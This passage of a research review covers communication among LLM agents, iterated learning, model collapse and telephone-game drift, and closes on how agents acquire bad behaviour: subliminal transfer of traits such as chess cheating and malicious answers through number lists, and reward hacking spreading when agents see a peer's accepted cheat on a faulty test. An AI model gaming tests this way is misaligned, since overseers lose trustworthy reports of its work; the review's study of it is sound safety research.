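All five agents had the same eight functions, but the instructions didn't mention this or the other agents. Each agent's stated goal was to maximise its own average score. In one condition, the prompt also mentioned a shared message board and the tools for reading and posting, without asking the agent to use them. These are the averages over ten runs for the nine models that posted anything:

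| Model | Score without board | Score gain with board | Messages per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | +0.314 | 28.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | +0.113 | 27.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | +0.104 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | +0.023 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | +0.019 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | +0.015 | 6.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | +0.012 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 0.000 | 8.2 |
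| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | −0.006 | 4.6 |

GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never posted on the board. Models that did better alone generally posted more, but posting didn't always help. Fable agents usually found the board empty, solved their tasks alone and posted a summary at the end, when it was too late to be useful.

Argon had the largest gain, even though Astra posted more. In one run the researchers examined closely, Argon agents asked their peers to hold their queries until the first results were in, then divided up the remaining tests. Astra agents working on the same functions first shared results after using seven of their eight queries, so they had little left to coordinate. Argon's messages also contained more requests for action across the ten runs. These differences could explain Argon's larger gain, but the evidence is a few runs and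 message labels that were assigned by GPT-6 Astra and not independently checked by a human.

### When agents exchange more

Theories of animal social learning predict that an individual will rely more on others when learning alone is difficult and when others face the same problem. Eichhorn and colleagues tested both predictions by varying the number of queries per function from 4 to 32 and the number of shared functions from none to all eight. They used five models for this part, which excluded Argon, and Luna sent no messages in any of the tests.

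The four other models posted more on average when agents shared functions. Sol's messages suggest that agents used their first exchanges to find out whether talking was worthwhile. With 16 queries per function, a group posted about 3.5 messages before first reading one from a peer, whether or not its agents shared functions. After that, groups posted another 7.7 messages on average if they shared no functions and another 31.8 if they shared all eight. In one run without shared functions, an agent compared its results with a peer's, reported that they didn't match, and never posted again.

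The results for query budget were less consistent. Terra and Fable posted more when they had fewer queries, as the theory predicts. Sol and Astra posted most, and gained most, with 8 or 16 queries. With only four, they often asked for general advice and rarely noticed that they were working on the same functions. With 32, some agents judged that they had enough data of their own, and the benefit of the board largely disappeared.

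Some agents communicated even without messaging tools. In another test, the researchers removed the board and left a request for data, written as if by another agent, in a file in a shared folder that the instructions didn't mention. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in the folder in every run with four or eight queries. Of the 150 Luna agents, 149 found the request, but none wrote a message. When the folder was empty, no agent of any tested model started an exchange. The researchers modelled the test on a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents turned a shared cache into a message board.

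### Why the two studies differ

One difference is the strength of the models. Jha and colleagues mostly used small models cheap enough to run many times, whereas the models that gained most in the message-board study were among the strongest available. But strength can't explain everything, because when working alone, Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did almost as well as Argon, yet they gained almost nothing from the board.

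The agents also had different observations to share. Five agents that query different inputs can pool 40 observations of each function, while an agent alone has eight. Much of the gain may therefore come from more data. In the skill-file experiment, all the agents practised on the same 100 tasks, so copying a file gave an agent the results of a peer's search but no new examples.

Jha and colleagues found a similar effect in a smaller experiment with eight ready-made procedures for scheduling jobs. Social agents did better when solo agents could use only the procedure they started with. Once solo agents could also obtain all eight procedures, most of the social agents' advantage disappeared.

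Communication also interfered less with individual learning in the message-board study. Reading a message used some of an agent's tokens and steps but none of its queries, so agents could learn from others and still make all their own observations. In the skill-file experiment, by contrast, copying took the place of a revision, and in the bandit it used tokens that an agent might need for its pull.

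Groups with and without the board had the same total number of queries, but Eichhorn and colleagues did not match the groups' token use, so the results don't show a social advantage at matched cost in Jha's sense. Running Argon, Sol and Astra in the bandit would help separate the effect of stronger models from that of pooling data.

### Teams with a shared goal

Agents in both studies pursued their own scores. In many practical systems, agents instead work on the same problem and only the best solution matters. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared teams of communicating agents with the best result from the same number of independent agents. They explain why communication can help with a task that has several steps. If Xᵢⱼ is the time agent i needs for step j, the completion times are

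T_independent = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ and T_team = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ.

Suppose one agent needs 1 hour for the first step and 9 for the second, while another needs 8 and 2. Working independently, both take 10 hours. If each step's solution is shared as soon as either agent finds it, the team takes 1 + 2 = 3 hours. This calculation assumes that sharing takes no time and that the agents keep trying different approaches. If they all copy the same approach, adding more agents saves little time.

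Park and colleagues tested whether agents do better when they can learn from one another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model for which the games were very hard. Teams of five succeeded in 8.0% of attempts, while the best of five independent agents succeeded in 2.2%. Matching the teams took 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. The gains were concentrated in a few games, including one that no agent solved in 64 solo attempts but teams solved 65% of the time.

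Teams could also combine partial solutions. In a 96-hour contest to write the smallest program that accurately recognises handwritten digits, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents produced one of 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working independently reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461. Near the end, one agent's design was 1,993 bytes, larger than the team's best of 1,970. Combining it with part of another agent's design produced a 1,959-byte program, and a further change reduced that to 1,957.

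The instructions probably helped the agents avoid the narrow search seen in the bandit task. The instructions were to start with different approaches, copy a peer only after seeing a clearly better result, and keep at least one variation of their own. But coordination slowed the teams down at first. In the games, independent agents were ahead until each agent had used about 400,000 output tokens.

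### How large a team should be

A larger team has more findings to share, but its members may converge on one idea. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of organizing 100 agents on tasks such as writing fast code and formal proofs. With Qwen3.8-27B, ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the two were compared.

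If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σa_N,

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and a_N is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula gives 81.7 for the best of 100. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives 92.1 for the best of ten teams. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it has to have a much higher average to compete.

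The agents' messages showed why sharing could both help and hurt. In one run, an agent found a new best solution, and ten minutes later six of its eight teammates had submitted the same one. Sharing spreads progress quickly but can also end the search for alternatives. On the three tasks compared, teams that had a manager assigning the work instead of a shared forum did worse than both ordinary teams and independent agents, partly because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. The results for very large teams are less certain, because Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each size.

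Training may help agents better balance working alone with communicating. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach agents when to work alone, share findings or read messages. With matched budgets for training and use, communication cut repeated work by nearly 50%, and the agents beat the best of an equal number of independent attempts by up to 9.4 percentage points.

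### When communication adds little

Messaging doesn't guarantee better results. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to add two different features to the same program. Messages reduced conflicts between their edits but did not significantly raise the success rate, although agents spent up to 20% of their steps communicating. Two agents could agree on which lines each would change and still make incompatible assumptions about what the code should do. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were much older than the ones that gained from the message board.

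Park and colleagues also found no benefit on a set of 89 command-line tasks. Teams of two succeeded 60.7% of the time, while at least one of two independent agents succeeded 62.4% of the time. This small difference means little because there were only a few runs. Unlike the games and the digit-recognition contest, the tasks often gave agents no reliable way to measure progress before submitting, so an agent couldn't easily tell whether a peer's idea was worth adopting.

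A large apparent gain from sharing information can come from how researchers assign the work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's findings were outside the areas where the independent agents had been told to look. Within those areas, both sets of agents used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

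In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), coding agents searched for better programs. They could discover strong programs independently, but sharing made the search faster and helped the weaker agents catch up.

Anthropic also tested whether groups could combine facts that only some members knew. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were divided among them. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. The groups often failed to mention the facts they needed or give them enough weight.

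### What prompts agents to share

Agents may use one another's work without contributing anything in return. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents looked for ways to improve a language model through further training. During the first 15.8 hours, they read one another's files 37 times but wrote no notes for their teammates. The operator then told them that the final result would be based on the team's submission. After that, they shared without further prompting. All four were using one successful change to the training method within six hours of an agent first trying it.

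An instruction that has nothing to do with cooperation can affect whether agents coordinate. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents whose tasks depended on one another's results. They could all write to the same storage but weren't told it was shared. One model coordinated in 50 of 50 simulated worlds when instructed to check the workspace again before submitting, and in only 1 of 50 without that instruction. Eichhorn and colleagues also told their agents to explore the whole workspace, which may be one reason so many found the message in the shared folder.

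## What happens to knowledge that is copied again and again?

When an agent copies a peer's skill file, the peer may have copied it from another agent. Each copy can change the information slightly. Random changes gradually degrade it. If learners all tend to change it in the same way, it drifts in one direction, even though each copy differs little from the one before.

Researchers study repeated copying with iterated learning, a model in which each learner's output is the next learner's data. The first learner sees some examples, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses it to produce new examples. The second learner sees only these new examples and produces examples for the third in the same way. Simon Kirby introduced the model in 2001 to study how languages change as each generation learns from the last.

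### Where a long chain ends up

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens when learners follow Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

The prior, P(h), is the probability a learner gives hypothesis h before seeing the data d, and P(h | d) is the probability it gives h afterwards. P(d | h) is the probability that h would produce d, and P(d) is the average of P(d | h) over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The learner then picks a hypothesis at random, choosing each h with probability P(h | d).

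Suppose that mushrooms with dark stalks are either poisonous or safe, and that every learner starts with a prior of 0.7 for "poisonous" and 0.3 for "safe". Each learner hears one message from its predecessor, which matches the predecessor's belief 90% of the time. A learner that hears "poisonous" gives that hypothesis a probability of

0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.95.

A learner that hears "safe" still gives "poisonous" a probability of 0.21. Taking both possible messages into account, a learner picks "poisonous" with probability 0.88 if its predecessor believed it and 0.28 if its predecessor believed the opposite. These are the chances that later learners will pick "poisonous":

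| Learners after the first | First learner believed "poisonous" | First learner believed "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

After ten steps, the first learner's belief makes almost no difference. The chance settles at the prior, 0.7, where switches in the two directions balance because 0.7 × 0.12 and 0.3 × 0.28 both equal 0.084. Whether the mushrooms are really poisonous does not affect the outcome.

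Griffiths and Kalish prove that such chains converge to the prior however many hypotheses there are and however much data each learner receives, provided that learners can move from any hypothesis to any other. This happens because the prior affects every step, while the first learner's data enter the chain only once. More data per learner only slow convergence. In the example, with three messages per learner, covering nine-tenths of the distance to 0.7 takes about 19 steps instead of four or five. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, confirmed the prediction with a chain of people who learned mathematical functions from one another's answers.

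The proof assumes that all learners share the same prior, that each has one teacher, and that none of them checks what it is taught against the world. In later models where learners had several teachers, or where the structure of the world affected what they talked about, the outcome no longer depended on the prior alone. The chain also leaves out selection of the best teachers, and such selection counteracts drift in Acerbi and Parisi's simulations.

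### When learners pick the likeliest hypothesis

The result changes if learners always choose the hypothesis they consider most probable. In the mushroom example, a learner that hears "safe" gives "safe" a probability of 0.79 and therefore picks it. Every learner believes whatever it hears. One message in ten is wrong, whichever belief the sender holds, so in the long run each belief occurs half the time, despite the learners' preference for "poisonous".

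The same rule can exaggerate a preference. Suppose half of all messages fit both hypotheses equally well. A learner that hears one of these relies on its prior and picks "poisonous" every time, which raises the long-run share of "poisonous" to 92%. The share is the same for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9, so even a 51% preference leads to a 92% share. If the messages are wrong more than 30% of the time, a prior of 0.7 outweighs any single message, and every learner after the first picks "poisonous".

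Small biases in artificial learners could have large effects after many copies. Griffiths and Kalish point out that training a neural network by gradually adjusting its weights can amount to picking the likeliest hypothesis, so a chain of networks need not behave like a chain of learners that choose hypotheses at random.

### How copying can create order

Repeated copying doesn't always degrade what learners pass on. A language for ten colours and ten shapes could have an unrelated word for each of the 100 combinations. A learner that hears only 50 of these words has to invent the rest, and the next learner will lose half of the words again. If the language instead combines a colour word with a shape word, a learner that hears names for 50 combinations will almost certainly hear all 20 words and can name all 100 combinations. Languages of this kind, which linguists call compositional, survive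 much better when each generation hears only part of the language.

*Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) describes compositional structure as a language's adaptation to a narrow bottleneck, the small amount of data passed to each learner. Nobody in the chain has to plan it. This explanation depends partly on how learners choose a hypothesis. In Griffiths and Kalish's analysis, the size of the bottleneck matters when learners pick the most likely hypothesis. It doesn't affect where the chain ends up if they choose at random from their revised beliefs, so any structure must then come from the prior.

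Smith (2002), in *The cultural evolution of communication in a population of neural networks*, tested which biases allow a usable signalling system to develop. Each agent was a network that connected ten meanings to ten signals, and to express a meaning it used the signal with the strongest connection. When a newcomer saw an agent use a signal for a meaning, it changed its connections by four amounts:

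- α for the connection between that meaning and that signal;
- β for connections between that meaning and other signals;
- γ for connections between other meanings and that signal;
- δ for all the remaining connections.

Each amount could be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 81 possible learning rules. Smith tried each rule in a population of 100 agents. At every step, the simulation removed a random agent and added a newcomer. The newcomer learned from three randomly chosen examples, each showing another agent's complete set of signals. Agents that communicated well had no better chance of surviving or teaching.

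Of the 81 rules, 31 let a single agent learn a perfect system from clear examples. Only 18 let a population keep a perfect system for 2,000 steps when 5% of the signals were wrong, and only nine let a population build one from random signals.

Those nine are the rules with α > β and δ > γ. The first condition makes a newcomer repeat the signal it has seen for a meaning, and the second makes it avoid using that signal for any other meaning. Learners with this bias gradually eliminate ambiguous signals, although nothing rewards them for being understood. Learners with α > β and δ = γ lack this bias. They can preserve a good system, but if they start from random signals, they settle on an arbitrary assignment in which several meanings may share a signal, and about 65% of messages are understood. Learners with the other 13 rules can also learn a perfect system, but they favour shared signals,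 and their populations lose it.

Smith found the same helpful bias in earlier models. In Hutchins and Hazlehurst's, for example, the agents had to redraw the scenes, which kept their signals distinct. Whether repeated copying builds or ruins a language can therefore depend on a small detail of how each agent learns.

### Model collapse

Language models increasingly train on text written by other models, sometimes unintentionally, because so much of it is now on the internet. Model collapse is a decline in quality or variety when each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues distinguish an early stage, in which models lose rare cases, from a late one, in which their output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

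Repeatedly fitting a bell curve is a simple way to see how this happens. Suppose people's heights have a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 100. The first "model" is a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the measured heights of 100 people. The second is fitted in the same way to 100 heights drawn at random from the first, and so on.

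A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one. If each model uses the average squared distance from the sample mean as its variance, the expected variance is 99% of the previous model's. After 100 refits,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the expected variance has fallen from 100 to about 37, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 cm. If the mean stayed at 170 cm, the chance of drawing someone taller than two metres would fall from about 1 in 740 to less than 1 in 2 million.

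Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance corrects the 1% loss and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the actual variance still goes to zero eventually. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves only 99% of it. The variance shrinks in most chains, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average up. Even with the correction, a typical chain with 100 samples per generation retains a little over a third of its variance after 100 refits.

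The mean drifts too. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat this drift as a random walk whose steps get smaller as the samples get larger. If the standard deviation stayed at 10 cm, the typical error in the mean would be 1 cm after the first fit and 10 cm after the hundredth. Doubling the sample size each generation would keep the error below about 1.5 cm indefinitely, but would take an enormous amount of computing. Xu and colleagues show that slower growth is enough, as long as the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of generations. Biased estimates require even faster growth.

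Rare items in real text are the most likely to be lost. A phrase that appears in 1 of every 200 documents has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If the next model learns only from a sample that lacks the phrase and can't invent it, all later models will lack it too.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model from Meta, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on real text brought the model's perplexity to 34, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Each generation of the model then wrote a dataset of the same size to train the next. When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original each time, the model's predictions got only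 slightly worse.

The later models mostly produced text to which the first model would have given a high probability, but they also produced some sequences that it would never have generated. Part of the narrowing may come from the researchers' use of beam search to generate the text. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of choosing words at random, so it favours common phrasing even before any retraining.

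### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

In the bell-curve chain, all earlier data is discarded at each step. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that people don't delete the data already on the internet after training a model. New model outputs are added to human writing and older outputs, and the next model can train on all of it.

Accumulation makes a large difference to the heights. If each generation adds 100 new heights to the existing ones, the second batch moves the overall mean only half as far as it would alone, the third only a third as far, and so on. With the standard deviation again fixed at 10 cm, the expected squared error in the mean is

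1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64 cm².

If the old data are kept, the typical error never exceeds about 1.3 cm, compared with 10 cm after 100 generations without them. The original measurements make up only 1% of the total after 100 generations. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed experimentally that error stays limited when data accumulate, and two other groups proved it for certain kinds of models.

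Dohmatob and colleagues were much more pessimistic that same year. They proved that mixing real and synthetic data generally doesn't prevent what they call strong model collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that in their analysis, even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

Much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from different definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight meanings of the term, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, a complete loss of variety and the loss of rare cases. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because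 the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic failure of future models is unlikely, but they expect models to lose some rare information. They don't know how much or how quickly. Schaeffer also co-wrote the Gerstgrasser paper, so this is partly a defence of earlier work. But the argument about deletion is convincing on its own, and the team concedes that it may have misjudged how developers will train models.

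The two sides still do not fully agree. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse and that each generation may need fresh real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than if it had trained on the same amount of natural data.

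The number of different models may also matter. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that a varied set of models reduces the narrowing of ideas, but also that the field still has no general definition of collapse. Researchers on both sides can accept that a chain of models with no outside information and a fixed amount of data will deteriorate. They still disagree about how much damage synthetic data does when mixed with real data. A model's average error could also hide the loss of rare cases that Schaeffer and colleagues expect.

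### Telephone games with language models

Text can also drift when nobody retrains a model. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues passed texts along chains of 50 language-model agents. Each agent saw only the previous agent's output and an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it.

The researchers started with 20 texts written by people, which were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. They used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, and ran five chains for each combination of model, instruction and text, making 1,800 in all. After each step, software measured four properties:

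- toxicity, the estimated probability that the text is rude or disrespectful;
- positivity, from −1 for very negative to 1 for very positive;
- difficulty, roughly the years of schooling a reader would need;
- length in characters.

One chain began with an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the message had become a polite explanation of why the writer was ending the friendship. A chain that took inspiration from the original message ended with advice on forming genuine connections, and a chain that continued the message ended with a tribute to a dead friend.

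Toxicity generally fell quickly to almost zero. Rephrasing largely preserved positivity, while the two freer instructions tended to make texts more positive. On average, texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3, and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral.

Perez and colleagues describe these end states as attractors. For each property, they fitted a straight line,

final value = I + s × initial value,

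and calculated the attractor's position as I/(1 − s) and its strength as 1 − s. Suppose that I is 0.4 and s is 0.2 for positivity. A text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.3, and one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58. Both move towards the attractor at 0.5, whose strength is 0.8.

Attraction was strongest for toxicity. Across tasks, it was strongest when agents continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The design partly explains the difference between tasks, because an agent that continues a text passes on only its continuation, so the original wording disappears after one step. A further test with the smaller Llama 3 kept the task the same and varied how much each agent could change the text, from "very minor" to "radical" changes. More freedom again led to stronger attraction for every property except length.

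A straight line can also oversimplify what happened. With both Llama models, positivity split into two clusters, which a single attractor can't represent. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may drift towards different end states. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, changed the attractors in the two models where the researchers compared versions with and without it. It seemed to strengthen the pull towards low toxicity and weaken the pull on difficulty.

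Testing a model once can give a misleading picture of how it will behave in a chain. When agents took inspiration from a text, Mistral's output was less toxic than the smaller Llama 3's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. Chains that mixed the two models often, but not always, ended in a state between those the models reached separately, so testing each model in its own chain may not be enough to predict how a mixed chain will behave.

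## Can agents pick up bad behaviour from one another?

Agents can pick up bad behaviour from one another in at least three ways. A model that trains on another model's outputs can absorb traits that no reader would notice in the text. An agent can see a peer break a rule and follow the example, without any change to its weights. Agents can also plan something harmful together and divide up work that none of them could have finished alone. A remedy for one may not fix the others. For instance, clearing an agent's context removes a peer's bad example but not a trait acquired in training.

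### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's trait from data that have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. The usual experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, goes like this:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal.
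2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers train a student on the remaining lists. The student is a copy of the same model, without the instruction.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Scientific American describes the best-known case, in which the teacher named the owl as its favourite animal and the student then did too. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the higher rate. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

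Cloud and colleagues then used misaligned teachers, models that behave in ways their developers don't want. These teachers gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations from the lists, but the students still became more likely to give harmful answers.

A favourite animal is a simple trait, and an instruction can produce it just as well. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex traits. In one experiment, the teacher played chess against a program it could beat only by cheating, and it tried to cheat in every game. A student trained only on this teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of ordinary teachers, or of teachers altered at random, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

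In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student trained on lists of numbers that contained no names or French, yet it answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the most likely tokens, which contain more information than the written numbers. None of the students showed the behaviour as strongly as its teacher.

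### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights:

1. The teacher learns the trait, which changes its weights by a small amount Δ.
2. On any input, such as a list of numbers, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight.
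3. The student takes a small training step to reduce this difference. With squared error and a learning rate η, the step is ηJᵀJΔ.
4. Multiplying the student's step by the teacher's change gives Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|², which can't be negative.

The student's step therefore points at least partly in the direction of the teacher's change, unless the inputs reveal nothing about that change. If the teacher's change was a small training step towards favouring owls, the student's step will also make it favour owls a little more, even though its training data are only numbers.

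The delta rule from the mushroom experiments gives a simple example in a network whose output is the sum of two weights. Learning the trait raised the teacher's first weight by 0.2 and lowered its second by 0.1, so its output is 0.1 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student adds 0.05 to each of its weights. This moves its second weight away from the teacher's, but the distance between the two sets of weights still falls from 0.224 to 0.212.

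The argument works only if J is the same for both models. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that it is, because they start from the same weights. If the student started from different weights, those weights would affect its outputs differently, and matching the teacher's numbers could increase its preference for owls, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The proof also covers only the first small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps will go in the same direction.

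In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) checked the later training steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. A teacher network learned the digits. A student network started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

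The student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the trait comes from many small, slightly aligned steps, at least in a network this simple.

### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. In their experiments it occurred with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the test began with the same standard introduction as its training, but only 12.9% without it.

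Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. They also tested how much teacher and student need to have in common. For each pairing, they counted how often a student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical gain among those students (percentage points) |
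|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students beat all the controls than chance would explain. Shared starting weights therefore make the effect much stronger but are not necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two larger models, Qwen and OLMo, for three animals. Both findings could be right, because Tang and colleagues tested thousands of students and could detect a small effect in a minority of them.

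The effect can also occur when the teacher only scores what the student writes. Tang and colleagues found it in on-policy distillation, which works this way and often uses a teacher built from the same model as the student. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trait passed through a judge's scores alone, but the researchers did not detect transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

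### Keeping hidden traits out

The results so far suggest that the safest teacher is one built on a different model from the student. This greatly weakens transfer through numbers, but it may have less effect on transfer through ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text.

Scrambling the data is less reliable. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in one family of small models and 5% to 36% in another.

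A more precise method is to leave out the few tokens that carry most of the signal, which are those where teachers with different traits would write different things. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that ignoring these tokens in training mostly removes the transfer. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens per sequence accounted for about 70% of the difference between a biased and a neutral teacher. However, engineers need some idea of the trait to find these tokens. Kitkana and Arora's correction has the same drawback, because it uses real digits to identify which part of each step to remove.

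They also tested liminal training, which keeps the student close to its original behaviour early on and then gradually relaxes this constraint. It had worked in small language models, but here it mostly delayed the transfer, and the student still recognised 49% of digits. If prevention fails, engineers may be able to find the trait afterwards. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify acquired traits from the changes in a student's weights, without its training data.

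### Following a peer's example

An agent with fixed weights can still learn to cheat from what it reads. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with a total of 20,111 submissions by coding agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording their design and predictions in advance.

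Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could pass all the tests only by breaking the rule against tailoring, but it could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test.

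In one experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents worked for three rounds and could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round. An automatic label showed whether each submission had been accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That gap probably overstates the influence of the example. In the first round, when there was nothing to read, 33% of agents cheated, many more than the 4%. Teams with only honest work to show may have had problems on which the model was less inclined to cheat in the first place. Vaid's other experiments avoid this difficulty by planting the cheats. These are the percentages of agents that cheated in one of them:

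| Model | No accepted cheat shown | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

A single example strongly affected all three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

This doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are generally more resistant. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed agents five submissions from a model that had learned to trick the tests. With one kind of trick, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. With another kind, Opus 4.7 cheated in only 15%. Hu and colleagues add that a model may not copy a cheat either because it refuses or because it can't work out how to use it.

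### Permission or method?

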